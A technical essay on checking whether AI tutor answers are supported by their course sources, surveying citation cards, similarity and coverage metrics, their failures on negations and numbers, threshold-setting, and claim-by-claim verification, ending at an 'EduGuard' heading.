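CourseChat, the business school tutor at Lethbridge, lets students compare an answer with its sources. Clicking a citation opens a source card with an excerpt and, where available, the chapter, section or page. The cards stay closed until then, which leaves more room for the explanation. A lecture tutor could use similar cards to show a few lines of transcript, the slide and a button to play the segment.

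But a card can show a genuine excerpt under an answer that misrepresents it. Shapiro and Lindemann reviewed ten answers from the live system, chosen to diagnose problems rather than to estimate an error rate. Every citation led to a real source. The sources supported three answers, contradicted two and partly supported one. For the other four, the search had missed evidence that was in the course.

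They also tried a stricter design with a larger model, using twelve cases with fixed conversations and source passages so that failed searches could not cause errors. The model had to list its sources with exact quotations before answering, and software checked that each quotation was in the named source and that the citations matched. If an answer failed, the software replaced it with a preset message.

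Nine of the twelve answers passed, but one of those was materially wrong. The source described a benefit of holding cash under certain conditions, and the answer presented it as guaranteed. A tutor explaining the learning rate could make the same mistake by quoting "the loss can go up" exactly, linking it to 12:40 and then telling the student that the loss always goes up.

The software withheld the other three answers. It was right to do so in two cases, where the evidence was missing, but the third was a follow-up question the model should have been able to answer. Across the twelve cases, the new design did better than the existing tutor in five and worse in three, with three ties and one mixed result. Shapiro and Lindemann decided not to adopt it. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how often exact quotations accompany wrong answers, but one such case shows that the check can't rule them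 out.

Besides showing or withholding a doubtful answer, a tutor can send it to course staff for review. *AI Learn*, a student project at Virginia Tech by Assadzadeh, Aryal and colleagues, does this with answers that have low confidence scores. Staff can correct these answers and publish them in the course discussion. This would have helped with the follow-up question that CourseChat's check blocked. It would have caught the error about holding cash only if that answer had also received a low score or someone had reported it.

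## Measuring how closely an answer matches its source

Course staff can't check every answer, so developers often use software to score how closely each one resembles another text, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The meaning of the score depends first on which text the software compares the answer with.

### Source, reference answer or question

| Compared with | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
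| The cited segment | The answer resembles the passage that its link opens |
| All retrieved segments | The answer resembles something the search found |
| The whole lecture | The answer resembles something the lecturer said |
| A reference answer | The answer resembles one that an expert or annotator wrote |
| The student's question | The answer is about what the student asked |

Only comparisons with the cited segment, the retrieved segments or the whole lecture measure how similar an answer is to its source, and they can give different results. Suppose the tutor correctly says that the invented course starts at 0.01 but links the claim to the passage about the exam. The answer will score low against the cited segment. It will score high against the whole lecture, and also against the retrieved segments if the search found the 12:40 passage.

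Published scores for lecture tutors often come from reference answers instead. On LectQA-Vid, the set of short computer science videos, Shafiq and colleagues compared their system's answers with ones that annotators had written from the videos. One of their measures, F1, combines two shares:

precision = shared words / words in the tutor's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

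F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 between the answers and the references was 0.16 to 0.29, depending on the difficulty of the questions, while the cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.71 to 0.77. The system would seem much better to a reader who saw only the cosine similarity. Neither measure compares the answers with the lecture, so an answer can lose points for including something that the lecturer said but the annotator left out.

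*EduVidQA* (Ray, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset of 5,252 questions and answers from 296 computer science videos, most of it for training models and the rest for testing them. Of the questions, 270 came from YouTube comments, and graduate students with teaching experience wrote or corrected the answers. The students could consult textbooks and online references, so their answers may contain things the lecturer never said. A tutor that kept strictly to the lecture could lose points for leaving these out.

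GPT-4o generated the other 4,982 questions and answers from lecture transcripts. There were 6,546 at one stage, but Ray and colleagues removed almost a quarter of them because GPT-4o could answer them without the lecture. A model can therefore match a reference answer without seeing the source.

EduVidQA has six measures of similarity to the reference answer. On the questions from YouTube, GPT-4o's scores out of 100 were:

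| Measure | What it compares | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with a penalty for short answers | 15.0 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order | 32.9 |
| METEOR | Shared words, with more weight on recall and a penalty for scattered matches | 22.5 |
| Entailment score | Probability that the reference entails the answer | 29.3 |
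| FactQA precision | Share of the answer's facts that agree with the reference | 64.5 |
| FactQA recall | Share of the reference's facts that the answer contains | 26.0 |

One set of answers thus scores anywhere from 15 to 64. Scores also depend on the reference answers. Gemini 1.5 had a BLEU-1 score of 31.1 on the generated questions and 14.0 on the real ones. The generated reference answers average 123 words and the experts' average 45, so a long answer has fewer words to match in the experts' answers. GPT-4o and the experts also write differently, which may explain part of the gap.

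Ray and colleagues added three measures of teaching quality: clarity, encouragement of critical thinking, and use of techniques such as examples and step-by-step explanations. GPT-4o rated answers on each measure from 1 to 5 without a reference answer. For clarity, it gave its own answers an average of 4.16 and the experts' answers 3.59. Students in a small survey cited clarity most often when choosing between answers, but a clear answer can still have no support in the lecture.

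Other scores use only the question. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* documents one such measure in Ragas, a widely used toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that it would answer, three by default. The software then averages their cosine similarity to the question the student really asked:

answer relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cos(generated question, student's question)

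If the tutor wrongly says that the course starts with a learning rate of 0.1, the model will probably generate questions like "What learning rate does the course start with?" The correct answer would lead to much the same questions, so the mistake would barely affect the score. According to the documentation, the measure does not evaluate factual accuracy.

In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) show that a tutor's answers can be relevant but poorly supported by their source. They put 660 questions to an AI tutor covering three courses at Abertay University in Dundee. Average answer relevancy was 0.93 in machine learning, 0.94 in data structures and 0.88 in psychology. Ragas' separate faithfulness score, the share of an answer's claims that a language model finds support for in the retrieved passages, averaged 0.69, 0.61 and 0.50. Some of the missing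 support may be due to gaps in the course material rather than the tutor, because the researchers generated the questions from learning objectives that the material didn't necessarily cover.

### Counting shared words

The simplest answer-to-source measure is word coverage:

word coverage = words in the answer that also occur in the source / all words in the answer

A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the source. If "rate" appears three times in an answer and once in the source segment, only one of the three uses counts.

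To take word order into account, software can count runs of n consecutive words, known as n-grams:

n-gram coverage = n-word runs in the answer that also occur in the source / all n-word runs in the answer

Both measures divide by the length of the answer because a good answer uses only a small part of a lecture, and F1 would penalise it for everything it left out. If a tutor answers "For this course we start at 0.01", word for word as the lecturer said it, the answer's word coverage is 1 against both the 19-word passage at 12:40 and the whole lecture. Its F1 is 0.54 against the passage, with a precision of 7/7 and a recall of 7/19, but about 0.001 against a lecture of 11,703 words, the average in the Karlsruhe collection.

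*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) tested both measures on 544 answers that people had labelled for support in a given passage. Word coverage, which the paper calls K-Precision, had a correlation of 0.50 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. F1 against the same passages had a correlation of −0.10, meaning that answers with higher F1 scores tended to be slightly less well supported.

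Counting shared words still has an obvious weakness, which a single sentence from the invented lecture is enough to show. The lecturer said, "For this course we start at 0.01." The table scores three possible answers against that sentence:

| Answer | True of the course? | Words | Word pairs | Five-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For this course we start at 0.01 | Yes | 7/7 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| For this course we start at 0.1 | No | 6/7 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
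| Begin with a rate of one hundredth | Yes | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/3 |

The false answer, which nearly copies the source, scores 0.86 on single words, 0.83 on word pairs and 0.67 on five-word runs. The true paraphrase scores 0 on all three. The wrong number lowers the false answer's score more when longer runs are compared, but the true paraphrase does not score higher than the false answer at any run length.

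The result also depends on how the transcript writes numbers. If the transcript has "zero point zero one", neither the correct "0.01" nor the incorrect "0.1" matches it, so both sentences score 6/7 on words. Developers therefore need to convert numbers to one format before counting matches.

A longer source raises word coverage even when the answer stays the same. Against the whole 12:40 passage, the paraphrase scores 1/7, because the passage contains "rate". Over an entire lecture, the lecturer will almost certainly also say "begin", "with", "a", "of" and "one", raising the score to at least 6/7. The false answer would reach 7/7 if the lecturer mentioned 0.1 anywhere, even as a value to avoid. Five-word runs are much less likely to match by accident, so they suit long sources better.

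### Comparing embeddings

With embeddings, a paraphrase can score as a close match to the source. The software computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the source, as the search does for a question and a segment.

"Begin with a rate of one hundredth" should then score well above zero against the lecturer's sentence, though the exact value depends on the embedding model.

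One embedding for a whole lecture would say little about any particular sentence, so software usually divides long texts into overlapping windows. Kabra and colleagues, who built the office assistant EvidenT, used windows of 256 tokens that start every 50 tokens, for both the answer and the document. They then calculated two scores, where s(aᵢ, dⱼ) is the similarity of answer window i to document window j, and m is the number of answer windows:

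best match = the highest s(aᵢ, dⱼ) for any pair of windows

average match = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(aᵢ, dⱼ)

To compute the average match, the software takes each answer window's score against its closest document window and averages those scores. Suppose the answer and the lecture have two windows each. The first answer window scores 0.9 and 0.3 against the lecture windows, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.4. The best match is 0.9, but the average match is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The best match shows that some part of the answer resembles the lecture, while the average match gives some indication of whether the rest does too.

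Most tutor answers would fit into a single 256-token window, as would the typical generated reference answer in EduVidQA, where the average is 123 words. The best and average match are then identical, and an unsupported sentence is scored only together with the rest of the answer. A tutor's developers could use one window per sentence instead.

An average score can hide a poorly matched sentence. If three sentences score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.7, the same as if all four had scored 0.7. Word coverage has the same problem, since a 100-word answer copied from the lecture with one wrong number still scores 0.99. To catch isolated additions, developers should check the lowest sentence score as well as the average.

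Large sources also cause a problem, because an answer will tend to score better against a full lecture than against its cited segment, even if its relation to the subject hasn't changed. A lecture of 11,703 words has roughly 300 windows of the kind Kabra and colleagues used. Each extra window gives the answer another chance to match, which can raise the highest score but never lower it.

### Why 0.7 has no fixed meaning

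Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how much cosine similarity depends on the embedding model and on text length. They compared comments from two political Reddit forums with each other rather than with a source, but the formula is the same.

Random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924 with the model DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE, and 0.111 with mpnet. A score of 0.6 is thus only slightly above the level for random pairs with BGE and far above it with mpnet, but would be unusually low with DeBERTa. DeBERTa is an extreme case because its developers didn't train it to compare texts, whereas BGE and mpnet are made for that purpose.

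Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. Between 10 and 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, similarity was nearly flat with BGE, and with mpnet it fell as texts grew to about 40 words. Developers therefore can't assume that longer answers will always score higher, so they have to test their own model on their own texts.

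*Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) shows the effect in a simpler experiment. The questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a similarity of 0.06. Lengthening each question by repeating its text raised the similarity to 0.42 without adding any meaning.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that changes of subject within a text predicted severe bunching, in which embeddings of different texts become hard to tell apart, better than length did. The paper argues that length isn't the root cause. Longer texts usually cover more subjects, so Liu and Shu's test can't separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a window that covers the learning rate, the exam date and next week's reading is a poor comparison for a tutor's answer about any one of them.

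Similarity scores also depend on the kind of text being compared. In *ReGround*, Basch, Qu and Gurevych (2026) matched reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the parts of those papers that their authors cited in reply. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was only 0.377. A reviewer's criticism and the relevant results table may share little vocabulary, just as a tutor's everyday explanation may share little with a lecturer's derivation. When Basch and colleagues compared the same evidence with the authors' replies, which refer to it directly, the average rose to 0.431.

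A threshold that works in one course may therefore fail in another. One lecturer may give short definitions that a tutor can repeat, while another may work through long examples that it has to summarise. Courses also differ in segment length, answer length and range of subjects. Even with the same model, random pairs averaged 0.11 on the political forums and 0.02 on Stack Exchange. The same problem arises with question similarity in the Abertay results, where a minimum relevancy of 0.9 would be below the average for both computing courses but above the average for psychology.

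Before choosing a threshold, developers can score a sample of answers from the course against their correct segments and against random ones. If the two groups of scores overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them. Developers should repeat the test after changing the embedding model, the segment length or the usual length of the answers.

### EvidenT's near-perfect coverage

Kabra and colleagues report some of the highest answer-to-source scores in this field. They compared answers with the documents they cited, using the same questions, models and methods as in their citation tests:

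| Method | Model | Words | Five-word runs | Ten-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for citations | Smaller | 0.733 | 0.331 | 0.292 |
| | Larger | 0.887 | 0.436 | 0.324 |
| Asking for a citation after every sentence | Smaller | 0.736 | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| | Larger | 0.897 | 0.431 | 0.328 |
| EvidenT | Smaller | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| | Larger | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.979 |

With prompting alone, word coverage was between 0.73 and 0.90, but coverage of ten-word runs was only about 0.3. Those answers mostly used words from the documents, but in different sentences. With EvidenT, coverage barely fell as the runs got longer, so the answers were almost entirely copied text.

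The system's design makes such scores nearly inevitable. The filter checks the copied passages with the same formula as five-word coverage, and the answers stay close to the wording of the passages it keeps. High coverage confirms that these steps worked as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the answers were right.

It is also unclear which text was scored. For EvidenT, Kabra and colleagues say they gathered both the statements in the answers and the source passages behind them, and compared "these" with the documents. If the scores include the passages, they partly measure text that the filter had already matched.

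Coverage was too close to its maximum to distinguish a strict filter from a lenient one. In a separate test with the larger model, raising the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased coverage of ten-word runs only from 0.998 to 0.999, even though the stricter filter let through less unsupported content and kept fewer passages.

Kabra and colleagues compared windows using a model that reads both texts together, like a reranker, and gives scores with no fixed range. When they prompted the smaller model for citations, its best match was 3.28 but its average match was −0.39, so some parts of its answers fitted the documents much better than others. With EvidenT, the best match was 5.36 and the average was 4.39.

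The paper reports that, with the larger model, EvidenT's best match score is about 13% higher than prompting's. But the printed scores are 5.99 for EvidenT and 4.10 and 4.32 for prompting, which are increases of 46% and 39%. These percentages mean little because the scale runs below zero and so has no natural starting point.

A tutor could achieve the same near-perfect coverage by reading out the transcript, so developers who reward coverage will encourage tutors to copy the lecture when they should explain it.

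### What the scores are good for

Similarity scores are most useful for purposes other than judging whether a claim is true, such as finding answers unrelated to the course. If an answer's best match anywhere in the lectures scores no higher than random pairs usually do, the tutor has probably misunderstood the question or gone off topic. Scoring each sentence separately can also catch a stray remark in an otherwise relevant answer, such as GPT-4's congratulations to a statistics student for coordinating with the disability support services. A low score doesn't prove an error, since a correct paraphrase may share no words with the lecturer's sentence.

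Scores can also help staff decide which answers to read first. Ranking works without a universal threshold as long as the answers compared are from the same course and of similar length. The Dublin tutor received about 270 questions a week. A teaching assistant with time to read 30 answers could start with those whose weakest sentence had the lowest score. It would be sensible to choose some of the 30 at random, because an answer that copies the lecturer's sentence but changes 0.01 to 0.1 would score high and be near the bottom of the reading list.

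Finally, developers can track the average score over time. A sudden fall after an update might mean that the search index is missing a lecture or that a new language model relies more on its training. But the answers might only have changed length, which Liu and Shu found is easy to mistake for a change in how closely they match the source.

An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa to measure how similar comments on the two political forums were. It concluded that conservative users' comments had become more alike after late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, while liberal users' comments had changed far less. But the average conservative comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To remove any real change in content, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between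 the groups.

On Stack Exchange, answers grew longer instead. On one of its sites, Super User, the average rose only from 103 to 109 words after ChatGPT's release, but similarity rose by 1.62 standard deviations. Random answers of matching length produced a rise of 1.90, so length accounted for the whole effect. These results come from DeBERTa. A tutor that uses an embedding model trained to compare texts should be less affected by length, but the scores of one such model, BGE, also rose with length on Reddit.

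A tutor's developers could adapt the test by replacing each answer and its lecture segment with a random pair from the whole term whose answer is about the same length. If the average for the random pairs falls as much as the average for the original pairs, the answers have probably changed in length rather than drifted away from the lectures.

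## What similarity scores miss

Some developers treat high similarity as evidence of support. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a method that pairs each sentence of an answer with the most similar sentence in the source. The method treats a high average similarity as a sign that the answer is grounded, and the sentence with the weakest match as the most likely hallucination. With a tutor, a false sentence that keeps the lecturer's wording can score high, and a true explanation in simpler words may score lowest.

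### Small edits that change the meaning

The lecturer in the invented course said, "If the learning rate is too large, the loss can go up." Suppose the tutor writes, "If the loss is too large, the learning rate can go up." This reverses cause and effect, but it uses the same twelve words, so its word coverage is 1. If the tutor writes only "The loss can go up," the answer drops the condition and still scores 1, even when coverage is measured on five-word runs.

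Embeddings are sensitive to word order, but they mostly reflect what a sentence is about, and neither edit changes that. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, attributes this to training, which gives similar embeddings to texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) adds that many models learn from question-answer pairs, and a sentence and its negation can both answer the same question.

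*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares two headlines that people rated almost identical in meaning, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models placed the first headline closer to its own negation than to the second headline, and the ninth scored the two pairs equally. The model bge-base gave the first headline a similarity score of 0.96 with its negation and 0.88 with the second headline.

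In a larger set of sentence pairs, when people had rated a paraphrase as nearly equivalent to the original sentence, it scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. When they had rated it as only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time. A tutor that explains something in its own words often produces the looser kind of paraphrase.

Similarity scores can be even less sensitive to negation in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a copy that changes "may be available" to "may very well be available", and finds a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the score to 0.98.

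Similarity scores also often miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers like 0.8, at 62%.

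That test is harder than noticing a changed number, because the model has to represent the fact that 20 is more than 15. Another of their experiments, closer to a tutor's problem, put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared neighbouring versions. The similarity scores clustered near 1, much more than they did for the numbers alone. Some of this clustering is reasonable, since 500 and 501 are close. But models also did better on the original questions when the researchers removed most of the surrounding words, so the rest of the sentence seems to obscure the number.

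### A guard that approved everything

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in working software that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

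The threshold was too low, since no broken rewrite scored below 0.83. But even with the best threshold for the test data, the guard would have done little better than guessing, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the broken ones. The guard was worst at spotting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

Frias attributes this to how people write, since reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models reached an AUROC of 0.79–0.90. AUROC is the chance that a check ranks a randomly chosen bad example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some embeddings therefore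 do reflect reversals in meaning, but in ordinary text the difference in wording outweighs them. The comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, all generated by a language model.

The same weakness affects tools that tutor developers might use. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building RAG systems, includes an evaluator that by default accepts an answer if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's examples, the evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

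### Faithful answers that score low

Similarity scores can also penalise good teaching. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024) had language models simplify sentences for people learning English. One sentence listed two main kinds of charter, bareboat and skippered. GPT-4 kept both terms and explained that the first means renting a boat without a crew and the second means renting it with a captain. This version had a similarity of only 0.60 to the original, while a light edit of another sentence scored 0.97.

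Three people then rated 45 simplifications from GPT-4 and 45 from Llama 3. They judged that the main idea was lost in 14.1% of their ratings for Llama 3 and 3.7% for GPT-4, even though Llama 3's simplifications were more similar to the originals on average (80%, compared with 67% for GPT-4). Llama 3 had left more sentences almost untouched, which raised its similarity.

Embeddings cope with simplification better than word-matching scores do. In an example from *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), "important officials and well known persons who visited the islands" becomes "important visitors to the islands". The embedding similarity is 0.90, but the score for shared word pairs is 0.27. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) cites earlier research showing that BLEU, another word-matching score, penalises legitimate simplification.

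Added explanations are harder to check because the source may not contain them. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. Annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanation, such as definitions and background, and about two-thirds of those had no support in the scientific abstract.

You and Guo's checker looks for answers to questions in the source instead of measuring similarity. With only the abstract as its source, it had an AUROC of 0.95 on simplified sentences and 0.73 on added explanations. Giving it medical textbooks and a clinical reference raised the AUROC on explanations to 0.81. Missing evidence is therefore part of the problem, whichever comparison method is used.

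Many additions to a lecture's content in a tutor's answer would be unsupported even if true, but a new worked example can be fully faithful. If the lecturer gives a formula and the tutor applies it to new numbers, every step follows from the lecture, although the numbers appear nowhere in it. Translation causes a similar problem, because a Spanish answer about an English lecture may share only names and symbols with the transcript. Multilingual embeddings can often match text across languages, but Alansari and Luqman warn that embedding-based checks can perform worse in languages with little training data.

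A tutor that blocked answers with low similarity scores would tend to block answers to students who had asked for a simpler explanation or another example.

### The Semantic Illusion

How often this happens depends on the threshold, which involves a trade-off between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of unfaithful answers that a check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful answers that it flags. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, fixed the detection rate at about 95% and measured the false alarm rate.

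Sinha's suspicion score is the average of three parts:

- 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest source document
- 1 minus an entailment model's score for the least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the source

To set the threshold, Sinha scored answers known to be hallucinated and sorted them from least to most suspicious. The threshold is the score 5% of the way up the list, and the check flags any answer with that score or higher. With 599 hallucinated answers, for example, the threshold is the 30th-lowest score, because (599 + 1) × 0.05 = 30. A new hallucinated answer then has a 30 in 600 chance of scoring below the threshold and not being flagged.

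This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the detection rate as long as new hallucinations resemble the ones in the list. It does not guarantee a false alarm rate, because it sets the threshold without using faithful answers.

| Test set | Hallucinated answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
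| RAGTruth | Written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

A check that flagged 95% of answers at random would have a false alarm rate of 95%, so the score was slightly worse than chance on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth.

On Natural Questions, hallucinated answers averaged 0.493 and faithful ones 0.110, so a threshold of 0.474 caught nearly all the hallucinations without flagging any faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, a small gap given that scores within each group typically varied by 0.12 to 0.14. Catching 95% of the hallucinations there required a threshold of 0.060, which flagged every faithful answer too. When the target was lowered to 80%, 90% of faithful answers were still flagged.

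Embedding similarity alone also had a false alarm rate of 100%, as did a larger embedding model from OpenAI, so the entailment and word-level parts did not cause this result.

Sinha also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each answer was faithful. It wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught just 67% of the hallucinations. The abstract compares that 7% with a 100% false alarm rate for similarity, which is unfair to similarity because the language model missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that similarity would still wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers if its threshold were set to catch 67% of hallucinations, so the language model does much better even when both catch the same share.

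### How far the result reaches

The 100% figure is not the most reliable. ChatGPT generated HaluEval's hallucinations on instruction, although Sinha describes them as real. Chen and colleagues found that such examples are unusually easy to recognise. A classifier they trained had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, but 66–69% on test sets with natural hallucinations. The F1 score here combines the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinations caught.

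Answer length may explain much of the failure. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), faithful answers in HaluEval's question-answering set average 14 characters and hallucinated ones 66. The embedding of a one- or two-word answer is unlikely to be close to that of a whole paragraph, so a correct answer can be flagged because it is short. If Sinha used this set, as the description suggests, the false alarms may be due more to short answers than to plausible falsehoods.

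RAGTruth is better evidence because its hallucinations arose naturally and people labelled them. But its false alarm rate comes from only 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 94.5%. The upper end is no better than random flagging. The WikiBio figure is weaker still, because 92% of the dataset's 238 texts contain hallucinations, which leaves about 19 faithful ones.

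Sinha explains the differences by concluding that GPT-3 made obvious errors, while newer models make plausible ones that embeddings can't detect. The paper bases this on the direction of the score reversing between WikiBio and HaluEval. But hallucinated answers had the higher average in both sets, with 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and a smaller gap of 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. The sets also differ in task, length and labelling, so comparing them can't show that better models make similarity less useful. All the models are now old, and none of the answers came from a tutor.

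Marín's later study seems to contradict Sinha, but it compared answers with the question, not the source, so it provides little evidence about whether the source supports an answer. Plain cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval, but its performance depended on the test set. Marín also had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and kept the right and wrong answers similar in length. The right answer was closer to the question in 69–78% of these pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88–97% on HaluEval.

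Subjects whose answers follow a fixed pattern, such as programming, were hardest, with a rate of only 57%. A non-expert asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, might say that it splits a query across several machines. This is wrong, but it has the form and much of the vocabulary of a correct explanation. All the wrong answers came from one person, but computing courses include many questions like this.

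### The case for a cheap first filter

The best case for similarity is as a quick first filter. Sinha suggests using it this way and sending only the flagged answers to a language model. The results on swapped answers support a version of this idea. Similarity caught 96% of them with no false alarms, and a tutor makes a comparable mistake when it answers from the wrong course or responds to a different question.

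For subtler errors, the filter would save little work. If 50 of a tutor's 1,000 answers are unfaithful and the RAGTruth rates apply, the filter would flag about 47 of them, along with 833 faithful answers. The language model would still have to read 880 of the 1,000 answers. The three unfaithful answers that passed the filter would get no further check.

The second check need not be expensive. Sinha puts the cost of GPT-4o-mini at about $0.10 per 1,000 answers, so checking all 1,889 answers from the Dublin tutor would have cost about 19 cents. Longer lecture passages and a stronger model would cost more, but probably not enough to justify skipping answers. A more sensible design would use very low similarity scores to catch answers about the wrong subject and send all the others to the second check.

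### Testing a threshold on the course

Before relying on any threshold, a tutor's operator needs someone who knows the course to label a sample of the tutor's real answers as faithful or unfaithful. Sinha's method can set a 95% threshold from as few as 19 unfaithful answers, but the threshold is then the lowest score among them, so one odd answer could decide it. Collecting 100 would be safer but harder. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, it would require labelling about 2,000 answers, more than the Dublin tutor produced in seven weeks.

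The operator can add artificial cases by taking sentences from the lectures and writing two versions of each, a near-copy with an error and a faithful rewording. Their results need separate reporting, since HaluEval shows how misleading artificial errors can be. The useful measurements are:

- **Detection rate by type of error:** changed numbers, missing negations, reversed causes, lost conditions and invented recommendations
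- **False alarm rate by type of faithful answer:** close copies, simpler explanations, translations and new worked examples
- **The same two rates using answer length alone:** if length does as well, similarity adds nothing

The comparison with length matters because unfaithful answers are often longer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 across 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

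Very short answers need their own test. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) left out answers of fewer than three tokens, which reduced its data from about 15,000 examples to 9,616. An operator who did the same would not learn how the check handles "0.01", which is a complete and correct answer to the student's question about the learning rate.

Finally, the operator should set the threshold on some lectures and test it on others, preferably by a different lecturer. Frias tried to repair the failed guard by measuring word overlap as well as cosine similarity, then fitted the new version on one collection of texts and tested it on two others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and broken rewrites, was 0.750 on the project's own test texts and 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session. Guessing would give 0.5.

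## Checking an answer claim by claim

Frias's repaired guard still gave one score to a whole rewrite. A more precise method takes an answer apart and tests each statement separately against the course material. It has five steps:

1. Software splits the answer into claims.
2. It searches the course material for evidence on each claim.
3. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
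4. The software combines these verdicts into a result for the whole answer.
5. The tutor releases the answer, rewrites it or declines to give one.

For the invented answer about learning rates, the first three steps should produce these verdicts:

| Claim | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Too large a learning rate can raise the loss | "If the learning rate is too large, the loss can go up" | Supported |
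| The course starts at 0.1 | "For this course we start at 0.01" | Contradicted |
| Too small a learning rate makes training slow | None | Not mentioned |
| The lecturer recommends the Adam optimiser | None | Not mentioned |

Only one claim in four has support, so the tutor shouldn't release the answer as it stands.

### Splitting the answer

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a checker for RAG answers in general. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims without access to the source, so the source can't influence their wording. The model has to keep negations, quantities, times and words like "may". In their example, an answer about a free trial includes the false claim "verification is not required". If the model dropped "not", the claim would match the source and pass.

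Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "it starts at 0.01" should become "the course starts with a learning rate of 0.01". Splitting too little and splitting too much both cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models sometimes treat a statement with several parts as one claim and accept it on partial evidence. For example, a model could accept "the course starts with a learning rate of 0.01 and uses Adam" when the lecture supports only one of the two parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting removes context. "If the learning rate is too large, the loss can go up" should stay one claim, because splitting it at the comma would separate "the loss can go up" from its condition.

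Models usually split answers into claims well. *VetScore* (2026), a study of long answers to veterinary questions, found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 hand-checked segments (9%). In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), an automatic tool found 86% of the claims that a person extracted from research summaries. The other 14% would never reach the judge, so an answer can score high because the splitter missed a bad claim.

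Splitting an answer into claims helps most with locating errors. Yu and colleagues compared their full method with a single prompt that asked the same model, GPT-4o mini, to mark the unsupported text. With the full method, the F1 score for detecting bad answers rose only from 0.727 to 0.776, but the score for marking the right words rose from 0.081 to 0.404. A tutor can correct part of an answer and keep the rest only if the error has been located.

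### EduGuard

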